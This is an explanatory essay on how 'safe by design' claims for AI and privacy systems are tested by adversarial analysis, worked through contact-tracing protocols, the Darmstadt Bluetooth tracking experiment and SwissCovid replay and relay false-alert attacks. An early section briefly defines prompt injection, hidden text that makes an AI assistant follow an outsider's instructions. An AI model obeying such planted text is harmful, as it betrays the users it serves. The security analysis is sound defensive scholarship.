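# When "safe by design" claims about AI architectures fail under adversarial analysis

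## What a safety guarantee for an AI architecture contains

An architectural guarantee is a claim that a system has some property because of its structure. A messaging company makes one when it tells users that its staff cannot read their messages because each phone encrypts a message before sending it and the company never holds the key. Such a claim has to hold even against people who are trying to make it fail, so security researchers examine it by adversarial analysis. They take the role of an attacker who knows the design and look for a situation in which the system lacks the property.

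AI developers now make claims of this kind about who can read what a user types to a chatbot, and about what a stranger's email can make an AI assistant do. The vocabulary for analyzing these claims comes from computer security and is older than the AI systems. Exposure notification, the phone-based system that warned people who had been near someone later diagnosed with COVID-19, is a convenient example for learning it because the protocol is short and its designers published it and described the attackers they had in mind.

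### Architecture, guarantees and test results

In a safety claim, it is useful to define "architecture" as the model plus the software, hardware and permissions around it, which is broader than the layout of a neural network that the term often means in machine learning. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an AI agent, meaning a model that directs its own steps and tool use, into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness consists of the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and websites it can reach from there. An agent that files travel expenses needs all four. Without a tool, the model can read a receipt but cannot submit it, and the same agent has access to different data on a company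 laptop than on a personal phone.

The wide sense of "architecture" matters because the parts around a model can limit the damage when the model goes wrong. If an agent has no tool that sends email, an instruction hidden in a document cannot make it send one, whatever text the model produces. That is a small architectural guarantee. An agent that can send email might forward nothing when testers show it ten thousand malicious documents, but that is a test result rather than an architectural guarantee.

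Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains why testing provides weaker evidence for AI than for ordinary software. Ordinary software follows rules written by programmers, so its behaviour is largely predictable in normal use. Nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training data, and many models respond differently to the same prompt each time. An attacker can also choose the input. A model that passed every test may therefore still misbehave. Testing is still useful because a guarantee about a design is worth little if the code departs from that design, and tests can reveal such departures.

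A contractual promise is also different from an architectural guarantee. A company can promise in its terms of service not to read users' conversations while remaining able to read them. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the protection in Meta's Incognito Chat, a private chatbot mode announced in May 2026, as "architectural rather than contractual". Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an account of the company's servers for AI requests, states that guarantees are strongest when they are "entirely technically enforceable". For that to hold, it must be possible to constrain and analyse every component that critically contributes to the guarantee. This condition is hard to meet when one of the components is a large neural network, which probably explains why most guarantees for AI products cover the structure around the model and leave the model's own behaviour to testing.

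### What "by design" commits a developer to

The phrases "safe by design", "private by design" and "secure by design" cover claims of very different strength. *Secure AI by Design Series* (Saad, 2025), a white paper on a Microsoft security blog, uses "secure by design" to describe a way of working, in which a company attends to security and governance throughout an AI system's life. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, also described how engineers should work when he said in June 2026 that helpful AI must be "built with privacy at every step" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But that same month he made an unconditional factual claim about every possible attacker, saying of users' requests to the new Siri, "They're never accessible to anyone" (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026).

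LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to "make frontier systems safe by design". Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the mathematical case for one such system as dependent on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee". Apple and Google used similar wording before the current AI products, when they announced in 2020 that their exposure notification project would have "user privacy and security central to the design".

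The phrase "safe by design" alone commits a developer to almost nothing, because no observation could show it to be false. To check the claim, a reader needs to know what safety property is supposed to hold, which systems it covers, which adversaries it holds against, what conditions it depends on, and what reason there is to believe it.

### The five parts

Those questions correspond to the five parts of a guarantee: a property, a system boundary, a threat model, assumptions and evidence. Meta published enough detail about one of its AI services to fill in all five. *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced the service, which lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their unread messages. The model is too large to run on a phone, so the messages must go to a server. Meta's headline claim was that "no one — including Meta and WhatsApp — can access them"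 there.

The property is that messages, including drafts, stay confidential. Meta adds two more properties, which could fail independently. An attacker should be unable to target one user without trying to compromise the whole system, and the servers should keep no access to messages after a session ends.

The system boundary separates the components the guarantee covers from everything else. Meta's list of things to protect includes the messages, the trusted software of the virtual machine that runs the model, the hardware underneath it and the cryptographic keys. The list does not include the user's own phone, so a thief who reads messages on an unlocked phone has not refuted the guarantee.

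Rescorla defines a threat model as a description of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. The attackers Meta names are insiders with access to its infrastructure, outside suppliers with access to components, and users who target other users.

Assumptions are things outside the guarantee that must be true for it to hold. Private Processing assumes that its confidential hardware is secure. This hardware consists of processors that encrypt data in use and attest which software is running. Meta concedes that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections of such hardware, and that someone with physical access to the machines may defeat them. Its engineers add other protections, including encrypted memory, monitoring of the machines and ordinary data-centre security. They disclosed the hardware risk, but the headline omitted it. Private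 Processing also relies on an outside company to relay requests so that Meta does not see the user's internet address. The relay does not hide the address if the two companies pool their records. A careful version of "no one can access them" would therefore add "as long as the processors' protections hold and the relay company does not pool its records with Meta's".

Evidence is whatever gives an outsider reason to believe the rest of the guarantee. Meta promised to publish the software images that run on its servers and the source code of some components, and to pay researchers who find faults. Before a user's device sends anything, it checks the server's attestation against a log kept by a third party. This check establishes which software is running, but someone has to read that software to find out whether it has flaws.

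### Kinds of attacker

Security researchers sort the parties in a protocol by how far they might misbehave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false messages, running altered software or refusing to answer. A defence against an honest-but-curious server may be useless against a malicious one, so a guarantee about "the server" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

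The threat model of DP-3T, the decentralised exposure notification protocol that a group of European academics published in April 2020, makes this distinction. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes seven types of adversary. The least capable is a regular user who looks only at the app's screen. "Tech-savvy" users can set up antennas and take the app apart. Some only inspect what the phone stores and transmits, while others broadcast their own identifiers and deviate from the protocol. The remaining types are eavesdroppers, health authorities, the people who run the server, states with subpoena powers, and organisations with unlimited budgets.

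In this scheme, whether the server is trusted depends on the property. The designers trust it to stay available and to pass on exposure data without adding or removing any. They do not trust it at all to protect users' privacy, which they intend to survive even if someone seizes the machine. They also assume that the app's developers will not slip in malicious code, because others would detect it. That assumption is about deterrence, so it should be scrutinized differently from an assumption about a cipher.

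AI products tend to have more parties than this. Rescorla counts the model's provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, the outside material that users feed into it and the external systems it contacts, all potentially hostile to one another. An honest-but-curious provider might read stored prompts, while a malicious one could also return false answers. The author of an email can attack the system without having an account on it by using prompt injection, which means planting text in material an AI system reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions.

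The threat model should assume that every one of these attackers knows the design. This follows the principle named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers, that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people see a design for it to stay secret, and replacing one after a leak means building a new system, whereas a key is easy to replace. The DP-3T designers applied the principle openly, and their threat model gives the tech-savvy user access to the server's source code. A defence has not met this standard until it has faced adaptive attacks, which are attacks devised with knowledge of that particular defence.

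### Breaks and out-of-scope attacks

A break shows that a claim, as stated, is false within its own threat model. An out-of-scope attack succeeds by using powers that the threat model excludes. For example, suppose the claim is that the operator of a contact-tracing server cannot find out who met whom. The claim is broken if the operator can reconstruct meetings from the data that phones ordinarily upload. A burglar who steals a phone and reads its contents has carried out a real attack, but the claim about the server operator still holds.

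Designers write their own threat models, so they can exclude attacks they cannot prevent. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems (Full Version)*, complain that the literature too often counts a threat model as realistic only if the authors can prove security under it or can fix the attacks by technical means. Their example is ROBERT, the protocol behind France's contact-tracing app. No change to that protocol could protect users from a compromised central server, so an analyst following this practice would exclude server compromise. The analysis would then find no problem, even though every user would remain exposed to whoever got into the server. Calling an attack "out of scope" narrows the safety claim without establishing how likely the attack is or how much harm it would do.

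### How exposure notification works

By March 2020, health officials in many countries could no longer keep up with contact tracing by interview, and interviews miss strangers, such as the passenger in the next seat on a bus. Several groups proposed that phones record encounters over Bluetooth instead. The most widely used design, the Google-Apple system, is built into Android and iOS and closely resembles DP-3T. More than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas used it, with at least 90 million downloads, according to *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2022), in which DP-3T's designers describe what they learned.

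Google and Apple's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* illustrates the system with Alice and Bob, two strangers who sit a few feet apart and have a long conversation. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) describes the mechanics.

1. Each phone generates a random 16-byte key every day. The key is valid for 144 intervals of ten minutes, which is 24 hours, and has no mathematical relation to the previous day's key. The phone keeps the last 14.
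2. From the daily key the phone derives a second key, K, using a standard one-way function. It then encrypts the number of the current ten-minute interval under K. The 16-byte result is the rolling identifier. It looks random to anyone without the daily key, while anyone who has that key can recompute all 144 possible identifiers for the day.
3. The phone broadcasts the identifier over Bluetooth, together with a little encrypted data about transmission power. It switches to a new identifier whenever its Bluetooth address changes, which happens about every 15 minutes according to Google and Apple's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*.
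4. Alice's phone stores the identifiers it receives from Bob's, and Bob's phone stores those from Alice's. Neither phone records a name or a place.
5. Bob tests positive. With the health authority's authorisation he uploads his daily keys for the days on which he could have infected others, 14 at most. A server collects the keys of everyone in Bob's position and distributes them to all participating phones.
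6. Alice's phone downloads the keys, recomputes the identifiers belonging to each and compares them with its own store, allowing two hours' discrepancy in the timing. When it finds Bob's, it decrypts the power data, which helps to estimate the distance. If the exposure was long and close enough by the health authority's threshold, Alice sees a warning.

Because the matching happens on Alice's phone, the server's operators can't tell that she and Bob met. If Alice never tests positive, her keys never leave her phone.

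DP-3T's simplest version differs mainly in the first step. The phone computes each day's key from the previous day's, SKₜ = H(SKₜ₋₁), where H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse. A diagnosed user uploads only the key for the first contagious day, from which other phones can compute the later keys but not the earlier ones. Assuming a contagious period of five days, Troncoso and colleagues put this version's download at 36 bytes per patient, against 2,880 bytes for a more private variant in which every identifier has its own random seed. However, anyone with the uploaded key can tell that all of that person's identifiers since the first contagious day came from one phone. The Google-Apple system falls between these two versions, since its keys link a diagnosed user's identifiers only within each day.

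In a centralised design, a server does the matching and receives more data. In Morio and colleagues' description of ROBERT, which the French government deployed in June 2020, every phone first registers with the server and receives a permanent identifier. The server, not the phone, generates the temporary identifiers that the phone will broadcast. After a diagnosis, the user uploads the identifiers that their phone has received from other people's phones. The server decrypts these to find the permanent identifiers behind them, calculates each contact's risk and sends out the warnings.

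The two designs expose different people to different observers. In the centralised one, someone with access to the server can unmask any broadcast identifier and infer who met whom, even among people who never tested positive, as long as they had been near someone who did. Troncoso and colleagues, who designed the rival protocol and so were not neutral, stress this danger and point to Singapore, which ran a centralised app and later gave its police access to the data. Their point about the server follows directly from how it works. The centralised design reveals less to other users. A warned user receives only the warning, with no information about its cause, whereas the decentralised server sends every participant the keys of everyone who reported a diagnosis. The central privacy dispute over DP-3T was whether a recipient could use those keys to recognise someone.

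### A guarantee filled in

Google and Apple state in the privacy considerations of their cryptography specification that a daily key "is required to correlate between a user's Rolling Proximity Identifiers". This means that a person collecting Bluetooth broadcasts cannot tell that two identifiers came from the same phone without that phone's key. The claim is simplest for people who never upload their keys. Google and Apple state the property and most of the assumptions, but the reader has to infer the boundary and the attacker.

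| Part | Content for this claim |
|---|---|
| Property | Nobody can tell from the broadcasts that two rolling identifiers came from the same phone, if its owner never uploads keys. |
| System boundary | Key generation, key storage and Bluetooth broadcasting on the phone. Cameras, Wi-Fi signals and the owner's other apps are outside. |
| Threat model | Someone who runs many Bluetooth receivers, knows the full specification and has every published key, and who wants to follow a particular phone. This person cannot read the phone's memory. |
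| Assumptions | The ciphers are sound, the random numbers are unpredictable, and the phone changes its Bluetooth address whenever it changes its identifier. |
| Evidence | The published specification, and mathematical proofs about the Bluetooth protocol. |

The proofs are by Danz and colleagues. According to Morio and colleagues, Danz's team analysed the cryptographic core of several designs by hand, including the Google-Apple system, and proved various privacy properties. The analysis left out the servers and the procedure for authorising uploads. That omission matters little for this particular claim, because a user who uploads nothing never goes through the procedure.

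The assumption about Bluetooth addresses is the weak one. Every Bluetooth broadcast carries an address, and if the address stays the same while the identifier changes, an observer can track the device by its address. The DP-3T designers knew this and wrote in a 2020 footnote that they assumed the two would change together. They later reported that many devices do not support changing addresses, and that an observer can track such a device about as easily as if it broadcast one fixed number.

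Following a phone whose Bluetooth address stays fixed takes only a Bluetooth receiver, which the threat model allows. This breaks the guarantee "nobody can follow the phone", but not the version that includes the assumption, because that version does not cover phones with fixed addresses. The owner of such a phone is equally trackable under either version, and is unlikely to have read the footnote stating the assumption.

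An app on its own could do little about this, since the operating system and the Bluetooth hardware control the address. Google and Apple write the operating systems, and their specification requires the address to change with each new identifier. The address is therefore inside the system boundary, and an auditor can check on a given phone whether the two change together.

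## Contact-tracing protocols and the recognition of people who tested positive

In a decentralised system, people who test positive and upload their keys give up some of the protection that other users keep. The DP-3T white paper states this. The dispute that followed was about how much protection they give up, and against whom.

### What the white paper promised

The edition of 25 May 2020 opens with a list of protections. Under the heading "Prevents tracking of users", Troncoso and colleagues write that "No entity can track users that have not reported a positive diagnosis." They add that, depending on which version of the protocol a country chooses, others can track people who have reported one, but only "in a small geographical region" whose size depends on how many Bluetooth receivers the tracker can deploy.

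The statement about undiagnosed users covers every attacker, since "no entity" includes governments, but it depends on conditions, including the footnoted assumption that a phone changes its Bluetooth address together with its identifier. The statement about diagnosed users is a concession, though it appears under a heading about prevention. It gives no figure for the size of the region, and the protocol doesn't limit that size, so only the tracker's budget does.

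Neither statement covers someone learning that a particular person tested positive. A neighbour can learn of Bob's diagnosis without tracking him. The designers discuss this later, in their privacy analysis. They write that only the patient and the health authority need to know about a positive test, but concede that a technically skilled user of any proximity-tracing system can work out which contacts reported one, and that decentralised systems make this easier.

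Public assurances usually left out these exceptions. Google and Apple promised to make privacy "central to the design" and did not distinguish between users. In the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), hundreds of scientists described DP-3T and three similar protocols as privacy-preserving. A member of the DP-3T team told BioAlps, a Swiss life-sciences association, that the Swiss app "cannot be used to know location, identities, or activities". As late as 2022, Troncoso and colleagues wrote in a computing magazine that their system "can only be used to notify contacts".

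### One recorded identifier and one published key

Serge Vaudenay raised an early objection in *Analysis of DP3T* (2020), which appeared on 8 April, five days after the white paper's first version. Vaudenay was a cryptographer at EPFL, the Swiss university where many of the designers also worked.

In his central argument, Alice sits beside Bob, and her phone records the identifier that Bob's phone is broadcasting. She notes that it is Bob's. If Bob later uploads his keys, Alice can learn that he tested positive by downloading the keys, as every phone does, recomputing his identifiers and finding the one she noted.

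Matching recorded identifiers against published keys is also how the system produces its warnings, so a stronger cipher would not help. The official app protects Bob by storing very little about each encounter. But the protocol is open, so Alice can run software that stores more. Bob's protection fails because it depends on everyone who receives his broadcasts storing only what the official app stores.

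Some of Vaudenay's scenarios need no preparation. A user who receives a warning may look up when the contact happened and remember being with only one person at that time. Other scenarios are deliberate. A paparazzo might collect celebrities' identifiers and wait for a match, or a "militia" might pool its members' records to find sick people and force them into isolation. Vaudenay proposed running the app inside tamper-resistant hardware so that even the phone's owner could not read the identifiers, but he admitted that deploying this would be a challenge.

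Google and Apple partly addressed the problem by building the protocol into the operating system, where users and ordinary apps cannot read the stored identifiers. This stops curious users from searching the identifiers on their own phones after a warning. It does not stop someone from recording the broadcasts with a separate receiver, because anyone in range can receive them.

### What the hash chain adds

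Following Bob is a separate harm from recognising him, and how far someone can follow him depends on how many identifiers a single published key covers. A phone that changes its identifier every L minutes uses n = (24 × 60)/L identifiers a day, or 96 if L is 15. If one key covers the whole day, a person who recorded one of Bob's identifiers at breakfast, and knew it was his, can link the other 95 to him, wherever anyone recorded them.

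Bob is exposed for longer in DP-3T's low-cost design, because anyone with the one key he uploads can hash it repeatedly to get the keys for every later day up to the upload. If he is contagious for five days, this links 480 identifiers, at 96 a day. Someone who recorded Bob's identifier on Monday and knew his name can then identify him in a recording from Thursday. After the upload, his phone picks a new random key, so later days stay private.

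Linked identifiers also help an attacker who has no particular person in mind. In an example from Troncoso and colleagues, an attacker learns that the same infected person was nearby at 10:11 and at 14:14. The attacker may have met many people each time but very few both times.

In the Google-Apple system, which has no such chain, a user who uploads 14 keys still exposes up to 14 × 96 = 1,344 identifiers, but in 14 separate groups.

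### The Darmstadt experiment

Vaudenay's analysis was theoretical, but Baumgärtner, Dmitrienko and colleagues (*Mind the GAP*, 2020) tested the tracking part against the Google-Apple design in Darmstadt, Germany. They set up Bluetooth receivers at six places where a person might not want to be seen or recorded: a residential area, the city hall, a police station, a clinic with a pharmacy, a pub, and a spot outside a head shop and a bookmaker. Two test users then followed chosen routes through the city.

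Google and Apple gave only health authorities and their developers access to the official interface, so the researchers wrote a simulator that generates identifiers according to the published specification. At first the recordings looked random. The researchers then simulated a positive test by releasing two users' keys, and the recordings showed where each user had been and when. User 1 had gone from the residential area past the clinic, the police station, the city hall and the pub, then back to the residential area. User 2 had gone from the city hall to the pub, then to the head shop and bookmaker. The two had left the city hall at about the same time, then arrived at the pub and left it together.

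Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude from this that User 1 probably lives near the first receiver and may have health and legal problems, and that the two users probably know each other. The inference about health and legal problems is weak, because a receiver outside a clinic also picks up people walking past, and these users were following a script. But an employer with the same data might draw the same conclusion, which would hurt the employee whether or not it was true.

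The experiment had two users and no real diagnoses, and the researchers did not recover anyone's name from the data. The small sample hardly matters for linking identifiers within one day, which follows directly from the specification. The keys change every 24 hours, so the specification alone does not show that identifiers can be linked across days. The researchers argue that regular habits such as a commute would connect at least some people's days, for up to two weeks, but they give no success rate. The experiment was a simulation, but after Germany released its official Corona-Warn-App in June 2020, the researchers captured that app's identifiers "without problems".

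They also estimated how many stations it would take to watch the whole city, which has about 160,000 inhabitants. Covering all 122 square kilometres with one station every 100 metres would take 12,200. Covering only the places where people have to pass would take 395 to 465: 25 for the trams, 60 to 80 for the buses, 60 for the railway, 200 to 250 for the roads and 50 for busy interchanges. They worked this out from transport maps and did not build the network, so no one knows what share of journeys it would catch.

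The number of people such a network could expose is also small. By the figures the researchers use elsewhere in the paper, Germany had 45.4 reported infections per 100,000 people in one week of mid-October 2020, and about a tenth of infected people uploaded their keys. In a city of Darmstadt's size, that would be about 73 infections and seven uploads. More than 400 stations would have revealed the movements of about seven people a week, although each person's record could go back two weeks, so the network seems an inefficient means of mass surveillance. The researchers recognise that the citywide infection rate matters much less to an attacker interested in one particular organisation.

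### The designers' reply

The designers' main answer, given by Troncoso and colleagues in their 2022 article, is that the protocol "fully protects non-positive users". They acknowledge that the bandwidth-saving versions make diagnosed users' broadcasts linkable. The Darmstadt recordings fit this account, since they were uninformative until the keys were published.

They also argue that no contact-tracing system can prevent recognition completely. Any such system must at least tell Alice whether she was near someone who tested positive. If Alice uses several accounts at different times, she can see which of them receives the warning and use that to narrow down who the contact was. In the project's response to Vaudenay, published on 23 April 2020, the designers called such attacks "inherent to all contact tracing systems", as he later quoted it.

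Finally, the designers think that few people are at risk. The white paper divides an attacker's contacts into three groups. Family and friends will probably tell the attacker about the diagnosis themselves. Strangers are hard to identify without expensive tools such as face-recognition cameras. The third group, which the designers consider the main one at risk, is people who share a routine with the attacker, such as passengers on a daily bus. The designers add that identifying patients in this way would probably break data protection law.

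This division works for an attacker who is a private individual, but less well for organisations. In *Centralized or Decentralized?*, a longer paper dated 6 May, Vaudenay (2020) points out that a hotel identifies its guests at check-in, a shop identifies customers who present a discount card, and a company identifies visitors at the entrance. A hotel therefore has the names of guests who are otherwise strangers to it. The law probably deters a hotel more than a nosy neighbour, because the hotel has a business to lose. However, the claim under examination was about what the architecture makes impossible, and a legal deterrent only discourages an attack.

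### The unlinkable design and its price

On 7 April, one day before Vaudenay published his analysis, the designers addressed linking by adding a second design, which they called unlinkable, to the white paper. He had analysed the 3 April version, which contained only the hash chain.

In the unlinkable design, a phone draws a new random seed for every 15-minute period and broadcasts the first 128 bits of the seed's hash as its identifier. A diagnosed user uploads the seeds but may leave out any periods they want to keep private. The server recomputes each identifier, hashes it together with its time period and adds the result to a Cuckoo filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a set without listing the set. Other phones download the filter rather than the seeds and test their own records against it. The designers set the filter to produce one false match per million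 users over five years.

Each identifier has its own seed, so nothing the server publishes links any two of them, but every phone in the country has to download more data. The designers also described a hybrid, in which one seed covers a window of a few hours, and noted that the Google-Apple system is this hybrid with a one-day window. The table assumes that each identifier lasts 15 minutes and that a person is contagious for five days. The white paper gives no download figure for the Google-Apple system, so the figure here counts only five 16-byte keys.

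| Design | Identifiers linked by one published value | Download per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost DP-3T | 480 | 36 bytes |
| Google-Apple | 96 | 80 bytes |
| Hybrid, four-hour window | 16 | 480 bytes |
| Hybrid, two-hour window | 8 | 960 bytes |
| Unlinkable DP-3T | None | 2,880 bytes |

At Germany's peak in the spring of 2020, with 6,294 new cases in a day, the unlinkable design would have required each phone to download 17.29 megabytes daily, compared with 0.19 for the low-cost design and 2.88 for the four-hour hybrid. By mid-May, with 933 new cases in a day, the unlinkable design would have required only 2.56. Troncoso and colleagues recommended a window of two or four hours and noted that a full-day window loses much of the benefit. The day-long trails that the Darmstadt team reconstructed therefore came from the choice of a long window, not from decentralised tracing itself. A published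 alternative would have cut each trail into pieces of a few hours and required a download of a few megabytes a day.

The unlinkable design does much less to prevent recognition. If Alice noted a single identifier and knows it was Bob's, she can test it against the filter and learn from a match that he tested positive. The designers say this "cannot be avoided". The design also depends on an honest server, because a malicious one could infer from upload timing which seeds came from the same person.

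### Would a central server have been better?

The designers' remaining argument is that centralised systems such as France's ROBERT are worse, because anyone who gets into the server can follow every user, sick or not. Vaudenay calls this the major problem of centralised systems, says that no technology protects users from a malicious server, and agrees that decentralised systems have "a clear advantage" on tracking.

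He judges centralised systems better at preventing the recognition of patients, because they publish no keys to compare against recordings. An attacker can still take a device with a dummy account near only one person and wait for a warning, but an operator can count and restrict accounts. ROBERT deactivates an account once it has received a warning, so n dummy accounts can expose at most n patients. Someone who passively records broadcasts in a decentralised system needs no account, and nobody can detect them. The DP-3T designers concede part of this in their own comparison, writing that centralised designs hide when, and how often, a user was near a patient.

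The two sides also disagree about the social graph, the record of who met whom. Supporters of DP-3T said that centralised systems reveal it to the server, which Vaudenay considers exaggerated. Phones running ROBERT send each contact separately through an anonymous channel. If the channel works, the server learns only the pseudonyms of people at risk. If a powerful server breaks the channel, it learns the contacts of people who reported a diagnosis, which he calls "scary enough", but it does not get the full graph. DP-3T's designers answer that ROBERT's protections do not work, and that the known part of the graph grows quickly as more patients upload their contacts. Both sides agree that a hostile and capable server could learn a good deal, so they disagree mostly about how likely such a server is.

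Vaudenay argues that decentralised systems can expose even undiagnosed users, because their phones keep the keys that produce their Bluetooth identifiers for about two weeks in case of a diagnosis. A centralised app deletes each identifier after using it. He imagines a burglary at which a Bluetooth sensor recorded an identifier. For the next two weeks, police could search suspects' phones for the key that produced it. The centralised app would leave less evidence on the phone, although police with access to the central server might not need the phone.

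He concludes that neither kind of system protects privacy acceptably, and compares the choice to one between plague and cholera. Anyone can be the adversary in a system without a central server, while in a system with one, "the adversary can only be the server".

Vaudenay also tries to show that centralised systems might produce more warnings. He assumes that a privacy-conscious person would rather use a decentralised app, because they fear the server, but would rather report a diagnosis in a centralised system, because reporting in a decentralised one exposes them to everyone nearby. Anyone willing to report in the decentralised system would then also report in the centralised one, if they had installed it. Some people would refuse to install a centralised app, but Vaudenay suspects that they would not report in a decentralised system either, so no warnings would be lost. However, someone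 who distrusts the police but gets on well with the neighbours might refuse the centralised app and happily report through the decentralised one.

In *ConTra Corona*, Beskorovajnov, Dörre and colleagues, a group in Karlsruhe, accept both sides' criticisms and propose their own protocol. They write that DP-3T does not sufficiently hide patients' status from their contacts, and that the centralised proposals offer no privacy against the server without further protections. In their protocol, phones broadcast one set of identifiers and use another, secret set to check for warnings. A warning reveals only the day of the encounter, several servers divide the work, and a check such as a text message makes dummy accounts harder to obtain. Their main proof assumes trusted servers, and a separate analysis covers servers that are honest but curious, so a malicious server remains a problem here too.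 Still, the design suggests that the choice between centralised and decentralised systems was less stark than it seemed, at least for a country with time to build something more complicated.

### Which claims failed

The promise to undiagnosed users holds up under certain conditions. Neither Vaudenay nor the Darmstadt team linked the identifiers of an undiagnosed person whose phone changed its address on time and did not share its keys. But the words "no entity" are too strong, because phones with fixed Bluetooth addresses can be tracked, and police who seize a phone can link two weeks of its identifiers. Seizure is outside the white paper's threat model, which gives states subpoena power over the health authority and the server but does not mention taking the phone, and the executive summary does not make this clear.

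The Darmstadt experiment confirmed the statement in the designers' white paper that others could track diagnosed users. The white paper calls the region where this could happen "small", which looks doubtful because the designers' threat model includes an adversary with an unlimited budget, who might be able to track users across a whole city. Nobody has built the network this would require, so the description is unsupported but has not been disproved.

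The assurance that the app "cannot be used to know location, identities, or activities" fails. It does not specify an attacker or make an exception for people who report a diagnosis, and the white paper had already contradicted it. The speaker may have meant that the app and its server do not collect such data, which is true. But a person deciding whether to install the app would want to know what others could learn about them if they did, and the assurance is wrong about that. The 2022 statement that the system "can only be used to notify contacts" fails for the same reason.

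In that article Troncoso and colleagues also describe the published keys as "not sensitive", because they carry no information about individuals or their locations. This is correct only until a key is combined with a recording. In the next paragraph they report that legal experts classed the keys as pseudonymous personal data under European law, which seems the better description.

The scientists' joint statement uses the term "privacy-preserving", which is too vague to disprove. DP-3T largely preserves privacy against its server, but it does not reliably hide a patient's diagnosis from the people they met. The companies knew about this weakness. *A taxonomy of attacks on the exposure notification system* (Faria, Rutecka and Pinto, 2026), which classifies 47 attacks, notes that Google's own published list of risks includes linking diagnosed users' keys to a person and linking keys across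 days.

The critics also overstated their case. In *Lessons from SwissCovid*, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020) write that people who report a diagnosis through the Swiss app "essentially go public". A published key contains no name. To recognise its owner, someone also needs a Bluetooth recording made within range of that person's phone, and some way of knowing that the person was there.

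## False exposure alerts and what a formal analysis could prove

An exposure notification system can keep every user's identity secret and still warn people who were never near a patient. A warned user would probably quarantine for several days, so *On the Effectiveness of Time Travel to Inject COVID-19 Alerts* (Iovino, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux) suggests that someone might use false alerts to remove a rival from a sporting competition or keep people from voting.

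### Why a forwarded identifier counts as a contact

Alice's phone cannot check who sent the rolling identifier it receives from Bob's phone, or from where. The designers left this check out on purpose, because a broadcast that proved its origin could help observers identify the sender. If Bob later uploads his keys, Alice's phone checks only that the identifier derives from one of them and that it arrived within two hours of when Bob's phone used it.

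An attacker can satisfy both checks without bringing Bob and Alice together. Suppose someone picks up Bob's identifier outside a test centre and rebroadcasts it in Alice's office. Alice's phone stores it as a contact with Bob, and if he tests positive and uploads his keys, she gets a warning. Researchers call this a replay when the attacker records the identifier and sends it later, and a relay when the attacker forwards it at once. The attacker does not need to know who Bob is, so protecting his identity does not prevent the attack.

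A digital signature would not stop a relay either, because a forwarded signature is as valid as the original. ROBERT, the centralised French protocol, authenticates its broadcasts, and phones running it reject any that are more than a few seconds old. This prevents replays, but Morio and colleagues found that relays still work. To stop relays, phones would need some evidence that they were in the same place.

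Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Replay Attacks* (2020), describes a location-based defence against replay attacks. Each phone would use a coarse location code when calculating its identifiers, so an identifier carried to another region would match nothing. The NCSC had proposed this, but privacy concerns ruled it out because the app would have needed access to GPS or mobile-antenna data.

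### The Swiss security test

On 28 May 2020, about a month before the Swiss app SwissCovid launched, the NCSC began collecting fault reports from anyone. Most entries in its official list, *SwissCovid Proximity Tracing System* (2021), concern problems such as tracing that would not switch on, unclear error messages and mistakes in the German text.

Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020) submitted a much broader report on 5 June. They warned that attackers could send false alerts to chosen phones, that users could send one to themselves to get paid time off, and that a patient might sell the code that authorises an upload. They also found a new weakness in the power data that accompanies each identifier. Encryption hides this data but does not prevent someone from altering it to make a distant transmitter seem close. Four days later, Paul-Olivier Dehaye of the data-rights group PersonalData.IO told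 the NCSC that an attacker could fill hundreds of phones with other people's identifiers and wait for one of those people to test positive.

The NCSC already knew that replays were possible. Its technical review had called them "the only real sabotage possibility we could find in the protocol". In *Replay Attacks*, dated 14 June, the NCSC argued that the app's benefits outweighed the risk. It expected high costs for an attacker. A targeted attack would work only until the victim's free test came back, and a large one would cause a noticeable rise in testing, after which the government could switch the app off.

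Some of this reasoning is doubtful. Iovino and colleagues report that a negative test did not release a warned person from quarantine in Switzerland. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2022), in *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals*, estimate that fewer than 2% of the app's alerts led to the discovery of an infection. Alerts followed by negative tests were therefore normal, and a moderate number of false alerts might have gone unnoticed.

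The Federal Office of Public Health then made a stronger claim. *SwissCovid* (Dehaye and Reardon, 2020) quotes the office as stating that attackers needed devices "physically in Switzerland", close to both the future patient and the victims for at least 15 minutes. On this account, nobody could carry out the attack from another country, and an attacker in Switzerland might face prosecution.

Dehaye and Reardon replied that an attacker needs to control devices in Switzerland but does not need to be there. Many phones already carry apps that scan for Bluetooth devices, often through third-party advertising code. The supplier of that code could use them to collect and rebroadcast identifiers without the phones' owners noticing.

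As evidence, they monitored a spirit-level app with more than ten million installations, whose developer was based in France. The app sent lists of nearby Bluetooth devices, together with the phone's precise location, to two outside companies. In a random sample of 1,550 Android apps, 63 had the permissions needed to do this. The researchers did not observe any app rebroadcasting identifiers or accuse anyone of planning to. Apple had begun to hide these broadcasts from apps, so the argument applied mainly to Android. The argument still undermines the claim that nobody could attack from abroad. The NCSC had itself noted in *Replay Attacks* that advertising code collects Bluetooth broadcasts, but had treated this only as a threat to privacy.

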